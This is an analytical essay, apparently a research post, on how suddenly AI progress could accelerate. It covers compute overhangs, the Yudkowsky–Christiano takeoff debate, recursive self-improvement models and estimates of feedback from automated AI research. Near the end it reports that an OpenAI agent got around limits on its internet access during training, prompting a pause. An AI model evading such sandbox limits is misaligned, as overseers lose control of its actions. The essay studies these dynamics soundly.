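In December 2024 DeepSeek, a Chinese company that grew out of a hedge fund, put the cost of the final training run for its V3 model at about $5.6 million, or 2.79 million chip-hours at $2 each. People often cite DeepSeek as proof that a small team can match the largest AI companies cheaply, but the company said this figure left out earlier research and experiments. If the final run used a tenth of DeepSeek's research computing, as at OpenAI in 2024, all of that computing would have cost about $56 million.

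Owning the hardware costs far more. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 Nvidia chips, which would have cost roughly $60 million at $30,000 each. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in January 2025 that DeepSeek's servers had cost about $1.6 billion. DeepSeek hasn't confirmed this, and the servers would last for years and serve many projects, so only part of that cost would go toward any one model. Even so, DeepSeek was small only by comparison with the largest American companies. It also improved the transformer rather than replacing it, and followed an approach that others had already shown to work. Its success therefore gives little reason to think an unknown method can overtake everyone, though it is good evidence that followers can catch up cheaply.

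Companies pursuing other methods can now raise large sums before they have a product. Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, had raised about $3 billion by April 2025 and planned to release nothing before superintelligence. Yann LeCun, who left Meta because he thinks LLMs won't reach human-level intelligence, raised about $1 billion in early 2026 for a company that builds AI to predict how the physical world behaves. The two sums together are roughly 3% to 4% of what the industry spends on AI research in a year, and the companies will spread them over several years.

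This funding makes Yudkowsky's scenario less likely in one respect, because if investors will pay billions for an alternative with no revenue, fewer promising approaches will have received less than $100 million. But investors mostly back famous researchers, and the work that worries Byrnes consists of small, openly published experiments. Companies that sell nothing also give outsiders no crude product to watch. If one of them found the decisive method, outsiders might have no warning even though heavy investment had come first.

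### Chips bought for another method

An *overhang* consists of existing resources, such as chips or data, that a new method could use at once. Most AI chips can run many kinds of neural network, so a data centre built for LLMs can switch to something else. Heavy investment in AI in general could therefore make the effects of a late new method more abrupt, contrary to what the steadiness prediction suggests.

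Greenblatt estimated that AlphaZero-like systems need 30 to 300 times more computing to go from a skilled human level to a strongly superhuman one. The world's stock of AI chips is growing about 3.3-fold a year, so it would take roughly three to five years to grow that much. A group whose new method reached the skilled human level on a small cluster wouldn't have to wait for that growth, because the extra chips would already exist. Ten H100s are enough for the training runs Byrnes expects, and Colossus 1 has the computing power of about 300,000 H100s, which is 30,000 times as much.

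Cunningham and colleagues give a reason to think this matters. Economists usually model AI capability as C = A × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the computing used in training. In that model, a tenfold better algorithm raises anyone's capability as much as ten times as many chips would. But if better algorithms need scale to work, they help only when there is enough training computing to use them. In the extreme case, raising A above T adds nothing. A group with ten chips would then gain little from a much better algorithm, while a company with a giant data centre would gain a lot immediately.

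On this account, a small group could make the discovery, but a large company would be better placed to use it. The small group could still sell the idea, publish it or rent chips to use it. At the rental price DeepSeek assumed, $2 per chip per hour, 30,000 chips would cost about $43 million a month. A well-funded start-up could afford that, but it might not be able to find that many chips in a shortage.

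Knowledge can form an overhang too. Byrnes thinks that once researchers understand the brain in broad outline, about 100,000 neuroscience papers will help them fill in the details quickly. Greenblatt thought this possible but unlikely, especially before AI can automate AI research. He agreed, though, that abundant computing and more people working on AI make a sudden algorithmic jump more likely. Heavy investment uses up the easy gains from known methods, but it also funds the search for new ones and the computers to exploit them.

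### What would favour each side

Byrnes predicts that there won't be any warning signs, so their absence can't test his view. His claims about LLMs are easier to check. If LLM-based systems learn to choose research questions and judge the results, as well as do the engineering, his main premise is wrong. If they still can do only the engineering after years of rising spending, it becomes more likely that they are missing an ingredient.

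His view would also gain support if a system learned a new job from scratch on a few dozen chips, better than LLMs trained on thousands, or if rivals took a long time to copy it. Christiano's view would gain support if the next important method first appeared as a weak and expensive addition to existing systems, and large companies were already spending on it when it overtook them. The record since 2017 looks more like Christiano's view, but it covers less than a decade and one broad family of methods.

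LLM agents might also discover the new method themselves. Byrnes doubts this, but says he isn't sure it would matter to him, because he is mainly worried about what happens afterwards. It would matter a great deal for the effort prediction, because years of spending on LLMs would have paid for the discovery, and so heavy investment would clearly have come first. The new method could still be as sudden as he fears.

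## Can progress be sudden even after heavy investment?

Heavy investment makes progress steadier if extra effort requires extra money, because developers that already spend what they can afford can't suddenly multiply their effort. But once AI systems do the research, a developer that makes its software twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on the chips it already owns. Research effort could then multiply without any extra spending.

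### The nuclear pile and the crossover

In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano argued that an AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before one that is great at it. Yudkowsky replied with an analogy to nuclear piles, the first reactors, which ran on a chain reaction. The reaction's *multiplication factor* is the average number of neutrons in one generation for each neutron in the previous one. Yudkowsky pointed out that a pile with a factor of 0.999 and one with a factor of 1.001 are almost the same machine but behave very differently.

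In the first pile, a burst of neutrons shrinks to about 37% of its size after 1,000 generations and to almost nothing after 10,000. In the second, it grows to about 2.7 times its size after 1,000 generations and about 22,000 times after 10,000. Yudkowsky agreed that a pile just below the threshold came before the earliest pile to cross it, but only by about an hour. He expected a gap of perhaps a month, and possibly an hour, between mediocre and great self-improving AI.

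Christiano answered that AI will overtake human researchers when it can improve AI as fast as they do. At a tenth of the human pace, AI would add little, but at the same pace it would double the total rate of progress, and from then on it would do most of the work. So if human researchers were doubling the efficiency of AI every year, the first doubling after the crossover should take months or a year. He saw no reason for the crossover to come only when AI could double its abilities in ten seconds. He compared this to cultural evolution, which in his view overtook biological evolution when the two were about equally fast.

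This argument works only if AI's own pace rises gradually up to the crossover. If it rises tenfold a year, AI takes a year to go from a tenth of the human pace to the human pace, and another year to reach ten times that pace. If it rises a thousandfold a year, each of those steps takes four months. If AI contributes almost nothing until somebody adds a missing ingredient, it could go from far below the human pace to far above it without spending any time near it.

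Yudkowsky also doubted that anybody could measure the crossover. He asked when exactly human intelligence had been as fast as evolution, and what the vertical axis on a graph of AI progress would be. Christiano suggested tracking how much computing a fixed task requires. METR has since tried to measure AI's contribution at Anthropic, and its estimates imply that AI made the company's progress about 1.8 times as fast. If the human and AI contributions simply add, AI was supplying about 0.8 times the human pace, close to the crossover. This mildly favours Christiano, because AI got that far while a new generation of models still took months to build. But AI was mostly assisting people, so nobody knows what pace it could sustain alone.

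### How long a generation takes

The pile analogy doesn't account for how fast the process grows. The first pile, built in Chicago in 1942, ran at a factor of about 1.0006, and its output doubled roughly every two minutes. Its operators could easily shut it down. Even a process above the threshold grows slowly if each generation adds little or takes a long time, and in AI a generation is a full cycle of research, training and testing.

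Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, works this out with a "reproduction number" for AI development:

*R* = *χ* × *a* ÷ *σ*

Here *a* is how much an improvement in AI raises the productivity of later research. The fraction *χ* is the part of that gain that survives review, testing and training and reaches the next system, and *σ* is how quickly further progress becomes harder. A small gain leads to larger gains in later cycles if *R* is above 1, and its effect fades if *R* is below 1.

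A gain can't grow by more than a factor of the reproduction number, *R*, per cycle, however fast the research goes. If a cycle takes six months, a gain needs more than three and a half years to double when *R* is 1.1, but six months when *R* is 2. A process with *R* just above 1 would therefore look like ordinary progress for years. A sudden leap requires *R* well above 1 or very short cycles.

Burtsev also concludes that fast progress is a poor sign of having crossed the threshold. More money or chips can speed up development without changing *R*, while a process that has just crossed the threshold may be too slow to notice. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had sped up therefore doesn't show whether its AI can keep speeding itself up.

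The companies may also cross the threshold together before any of them crosses it alone. Suppose two similar companies each have a reproduction number of 0.7 from their own improvements, and each also gains 0.4 from the other's, through publications, shared tools or staff who change jobs. Together they have a reproduction number of 1.1.

### When does automated research accelerate?

Tom Davidson, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, gave an example in a talk at Anthropic in September 2023. One AI researcher writes three papers in three months, and the ideas in them make it possible to run two such researchers on the same chips. The next doubling takes four papers, but two researchers share the work, so they finish in two months. Progress speeds up even though ideas are getting harder to find. If the second doubling takes eight papers instead, the two researchers need four months, and progress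 slows down. Progress therefore speeds up only if each doubling takes less than twice as much work as the one before.

A more general version needs only a few symbols. Let *A* be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much a given amount of computing can achieve, and let *E* be research effort. The yearly gain in efficiency is

gain in *A* = *k* × *E*^*λ* × *A*^*φ*

The constant *k* sets the overall scale. The exponent *λ* measures how well researchers work in parallel. If *λ* is 1, ten times as many researchers make progress ten times as fast, but if it is 0.3, they make progress only twice as fast. The exponent *φ* measures how the level already reached affects further progress. If *φ* is below 1, the same effort brings a smaller percentage gain as the software improves.

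While people do the research, *E* grows only as fast as companies hire staff and buy computers. Under full automation with a fixed number of chips, *E* grows in proportion to *A*, because software that is twice as efficient runs twice as many AI researchers. Replacing *E* with *cA*, where *c* is a constant, and dividing by *A* gives the growth rate:

growth rate of *A* = *k* × *c*^*λ* × *A*^(*λ* + *φ* − 1)

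As the software improves, its growth rate rises if *λ* + *φ* is greater than 1 and falls if the sum is less than 1. Each doubling takes 2^(1 − *λ* − *φ*) times as long as the last. The table shows what happens if the first takes six months, which is Christiano's figure for the doubling time when AI does most of the research.

| *λ* + *φ* | Fifth doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings (about 1,000-fold) |
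|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7.9 months | 11.2 months | 7.0 years |
| 1.0 | 6 months | 6 months | 5.0 years |
| 1.1 | 4.5 months | 3.2 months | 3.7 years |
| 1.5 | 1.5 months | 8 days | 1.7 years |

Yudkowsky is right that the threshold separates two kinds of future. At 1.1, the doublings shorten fast enough that an unlimited number would fit into about seven and a half years, so something else would have to stop the process. At 0.9, each doubling takes longer than the last. But Christiano is right that crossing the threshold doesn't cause an immediate leap, and an observer would struggle to tell 0.9 from 1.1 in the first two years. At 1.5, though, progress would soon be too fast for any human institution to keep up.

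Heavy investment beforehand doesn't settle which row of the table applies, because the exponents depend on how hard the remaining improvements are to find. How suddenly progress speeds up also depends on how quickly AI takes over the research. Suppose AI supplies a share *s* of research effort, in the sense that doubling AI labour alone multiplies total effort by 2^*s*. Progress then accelerates if *sλ* + *φ* > 1. Davidson's accelerating example has *λ* = 1 and *φ* of about 0.58, so progress accelerates once *s* exceeds about 42%. If *s* rises from a quarter to nearly 1 in a few months, a field could move from slowing down to strong acceleration in that time, whereas a rise over ten years would give people many years to notice.

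Davidson's best historical evidence in 2023 was inconclusive. Epoch AI had found that each doubling in the efficiency of image-recognition programs took slightly less than twice the effort of the one before. That is just above the threshold, but the data were noisy and came from a task much simpler than AI research.

### Davidson's 2023 forecast

Davidson tried to estimate the length of takeoff in a draft report from January 2023, which Cunningham and colleagues credit as an early formal model of takeoff. Its main quantity is *effective compute*, the computing power used to train an AI system, adjusted for the quality of the algorithms.

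Davidson measured takeoff from AI that could readily do 20% of the economy's cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2022, to AI that could do all of them. His best guess was that the second system would need 10,000 times as much effective compute as the first. This was a rough estimate based on comparisons such as the difference between chimpanzee and human brains and the way AI does much better at some tasks than others.

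Davidson expected investment to surge once AI visibly automated work. AI that could do 20% of the economy's tasks might add about $10 trillion a year to world output, while the world was spending about $20 billion a year on AI software research and $100 billion on hardware research. In his model, investors recognize AI's economic potential at a particular moment and then increase spending about as fast as governments expand weapons production in wartime. AI also does a growing share of the research. Davidson guessed that by the time AI could do 20% of the economy's tasks, it would be doing 20% to 40% of AI research tasks, which would make research 1.3 to 1.8 times as fast. In his simulations, automated research shortened takeoff by a factor of about 2.5.

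He thought effective compute would probably grow more than fivefold a year during this period, and perhaps a hundredfold. At those rates, a 10,000-fold increase takes two to six years. The table gives his probabilities, assuming AGI arrives by 2100. The last column shows how much they change if AGI needs only 10³¹ operations with 2020 algorithms, instead of his central estimate of 10³⁶.

| Going from 20% to 100% takes less than | Tasks in the whole economy | AI research tasks | Whole economy, if AGI needs 10³¹ operations |
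|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 10% | – | – |
| 1 year | 25% | 10% | 40% |
| 3 years | 50% | 30% | 70% |
| 10 years | 80% | 70% | 90% |

The estimates for the whole economy are faster because Davidson expected AI to automate its own research first. By the time it could do 20% of all work, it would already be speeding up AI development. He also gave about a 15% chance to a takeoff shorter than a year with no break in the trend, so most of his probability of a very fast takeoff doesn't depend on a break. He described all these numbers as still changing and the three-month estimate as especially unreliable.

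Davidson guessed that AI investment would start to surge in about 2034. Research spending is already at least five times his $20 billion figure, so much of the surge has come years early. By his reasoning, this makes takeoff somewhat slower, because less of the increase is left for the final years. However, the takeoffs of less than a year in his model rely mainly on developers quickly moving more of the world's existing chips into training. That could still happen, because final training runs use only about a tenth of developers' research compute.

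Davidson's later work focuses on how far better software could advance AI without more chips. In his talk at Anthropic, he estimated that the chips used to train an AI able to do all AI research could also run 40 million *forward passes* a second, each producing a small piece of output. Even if the AI needed a thousand passes to match one second of human thought, the developer would have the equivalent of 40,000 researchers, compared with the hundreds then working at a leading laboratory. He thought software might improve ten times as fast, which over a year would be like going from GPT-2 to nearly GPT-4.

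Christiano's crossover argument applies here too. Somewhat weaker AI researchers would also have run in large numbers, so they should have sped up research before the 40,000 arrived. This seems right if weaker researchers are useful in proportion to their ability. But if researchers with poor judgement mostly waste everyone else's time, tens of thousands of them could add very little, and a modest improvement could then make them all useful at about the same time.

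### Is the feedback strong enough yet?

In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues published the most direct estimate so far of whether there is a *self-sustaining acceleration*, in which AI progress keeps speeding up even if the number of researchers and the amount of computing power stop growing. Even if AI did all the research, progress could still slow down, because good ideas become harder to find.

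They break the feedback into three links and multiply their strengths. If the product is greater than 1, progress sustains its own acceleration:

return to research × gain in effort from better AI × gain in ability from better algorithms > 1

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Efficiency and effort have both been tripling each year, so the return is set at 1. The last link, from effective compute to capability, is estimated with the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which a tripling of effective compute has added about seven points. This gives a value of 6.5 in the model's units.

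They have almost no direct evidence on the middle link, so they calculate how strong it would have to be. Since 1 ÷ 6.5 is about 0.15, each extra point on the index has to make research about 15% more productive. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive to meet the condition.

They then estimate how strong the feedback loop has actually been. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released together with Claude Code in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers more productive. Anthropic's engineers later said that Claude made them four times as productive. Even if that is true, productivity rose by only about 9% per point. That gives the whole feedback loop a strength of a little under 0.6, and it would need a strength of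 1 to sustain itself. They think the engineers probably exaggerated, and note that engineers' work is only part of research, so the true figure is probably lower.

METR's later estimate also suggests that the gain per point is lower. If AI had made research 1.8 times as productive over the same 16 points, each point would have raised productivity by less than 4%.

But an average over 16 points can hide a recent rise. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight points, roughly half a year of progress at the frontier, it would be about 19% per point, enough to cross the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the loop is strengthening and don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon. They cite Anthropic's comparison of research decisions made by people and by Claude, in which Claude Mythos Preview did better than people 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for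 models released in 2025. If this holds up outside the company, it matters, because judgement is the part of research where agents have looked weakest.

The return to research is also uncertain. The paper lists estimates of the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency that range from 1.5-fold, which covers only small training runs, to tenfold, which covers every kind of software improvement. With the tenfold figure, the return would be about 2.1 and a gain of only 7% per point would be enough, so the loop could already be sustaining itself. With the 1.5-fold figure, the required gain would be about 42%. The paper describes its calculation as very rough, and better data could easily change the conclusion that AI is still below the threshold.

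The calculation also leaves out the effect of revenue. More capable AI earns more, which pays for more chips and data, and these improve the next system. Including this loop makes self-sustaining acceleration easier to reach. But data centres take time to build, so the loop would probably produce rapid progress rather than a sudden jump.

### What Forethought expects after full automation

Researchers at Forethought, a research organisation where Davidson now works, are more confident of rapid acceleration. Eth and Davidson (2025) argue in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* that fully automated research could overcome diminishing returns even without more chips.

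Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, a follow-up the same year, estimated the size of the effect. Their model combines the initial speed-up from automation, the returns to research, the difficulty of working in parallel, and how far software can improve before it reaches its limits. They gave about a 60% chance that software alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years into less than one. More chips would add to this. More than ten years of progress in less than one would look like a discontinuity to anyone who checked once a year, even if each advance were small.

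Davidson and Houlden call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and don't put much trust in the exact numbers. They also cite Greenblatt's scenario, in which a millionfold gain in software might turn 30,000 AI researchers at the level of top experts into 30 million much more capable ones, each thinking four times as fast as before.

These forecasts fit with Cunningham and colleagues' result better than they first appear to, because the Forethought researchers start from full automation, while the figure from Cunningham and colleagues describes a period in which people still directed the work and AI did only part of it. Their return to research of 1 also means that *λ* + *φ* = 1 in the simple model, because steady growth requires the return to equal *λ* ÷ (1 − *φ*). On that estimate, full automation with a fixed number of chips would bring AI research exactly to the threshold. Making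 each AI researcher smarter as well would push it over, while any shortage that AI couldn't work around would hold it below.

### What could hold it back

The amount of computing available for experiments is probably the most serious limit. Millions of AI researchers might think of a thousand ideas a day and still have to wait weeks to test each one. Davidson considered this the strongest objection to his own scenario, but he thought that AI researchers with plenty of time to think could find bugs before a run, stop failing experiments early and learn more from each result. Eth and Davidson add that better algorithms have reduced the computing that experiments need in the past, so experiments could keep getting faster.

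Nobody has good evidence on how far extra thinking can replace computing. Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate this in 2025 from how companies responded to price changes. Cunningham and colleagues report that the results were inconclusive, and suggest that laboratories randomly vary the staff and computing they give teams and compare the results. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much faster their work would go with twice the researchers, twice the computing or both.

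Training new models takes months, which also limits how short a cycle can be. Davidson replied that a developer whose software had improved 10,000-fold could train for one month instead of three and lose only a factor of three in effective compute. Many improvements, such as better prompts and tools, don't require a new model. These replies are reasonable, but they depend on software already improving very quickly, so they better explain how an acceleration could continue than how it would start.

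Researchers also get in each other's way, and a lower *λ* means they do so more. If *λ* is low but the return to research stays the same, the process remains on the same side of the threshold but accelerates more slowly. With a return of 1.5, each doubling takes 79% as long as the one before if *λ* is 1, but 93% as long if *λ* is 0.3. At a *λ* of 0.3, ten times as many AI researchers would only double the pace, so the initial jump would be smaller too.

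AI may also make only some parts of training more efficient, in which case the other parts limit the total gain (Amdahl's law). Cunningham and colleagues expect this to cause "growth spurts", in which progress speeds up and then stalls until AI learns to improve the remaining parts. A spurt could be abrupt and might give one company a decisive lead, even if it didn't start an endless acceleration.

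An experiment METR published in July 2026 supports this. Agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that people compete to train as quickly as possible. Human contributors paid a normal wage would cost about $2,500 for each 1% improvement. The agents found their first improvements much more cheaply, but nearly stopped making progress after a few thousand dollars per run. People's returns diminished much more slowly. The agents' curve comes from a single run on a small model, so it is weak evidence about the largest laboratories, but it suggests that running more agents for longer doesn't yet lead to continual improvement.

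The abilities that AI gains fastest may not be the decisive ones either. Cunningham and colleagues think a near-term acceleration is more likely to be limited to tasks that computers can grade than to cover every ability. But fully automated AI research could itself be a decisive capability. They also note that a narrow system might discover how to learn efficiently from little data, which would quickly spread its progress to other areas.

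### Holding back and then letting go

Progress could also be sudden if people hold back from using AI to speed up AI research and later start. Yudkowsky asked Christiano what would happen if a human gatekeeper held up AI research. Christiano said that in that case his prediction of a gradual speed-up would be wrong. He thought a hard takeoff was very likely if people refused to use AI to speed up AI progress, or couldn't for reasons other than the AI's ability, and then one day became willing.

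This follows from his crossover argument. If AI takes over research as soon as it can match people, it takes over at roughly the human pace. If laws or company rules delay that while AI keeps improving, it might be able to do research at ten times the human pace by the time anyone lets it. Progress would then speed up greatly within weeks, even if the underlying ability had grown gradually. Years of heavy investment would make the jump larger by widening the gap between what AI can do and what it is allowed to do.

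Two laboratories briefly paused some of their work in 2026. In *Path to Astra*, from September, OpenAI said that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it planned to release, a pause it announced on August 18. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until August 28. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on August 31, that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

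OpenAI went further in September, after an agent got around limits on its internet access during training. According to the Press Trust of India, the company said it would pause all other "training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI would resume training only once it was confident in additional safeguards.

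The August pauses were too short and too narrow to create the gap that Christiano described. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, it grows by only about 4% in two weeks. OpenAI was also delaying training, which slows the growth of AI's abilities as well as their use. Most of the danger comes from a rule that lets companies keep making AI better at research while forbidding them to use it for research.

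OpenAI's September pause comes closer to that, because running an agent that writes and tests code involves tool use. The pause covered only the company's most capable models, so staff could presumably still use older ones, and OpenAI paused training as well. If such a pause lasted a year while rivals kept publishing better methods and suppliers kept delivering chips, OpenAI could restart with far more computing power and better know-how than it had before. It could avoid most of the jump by returning to full use in stages, but competitors that hadn't paused would give it a reason to hurry.
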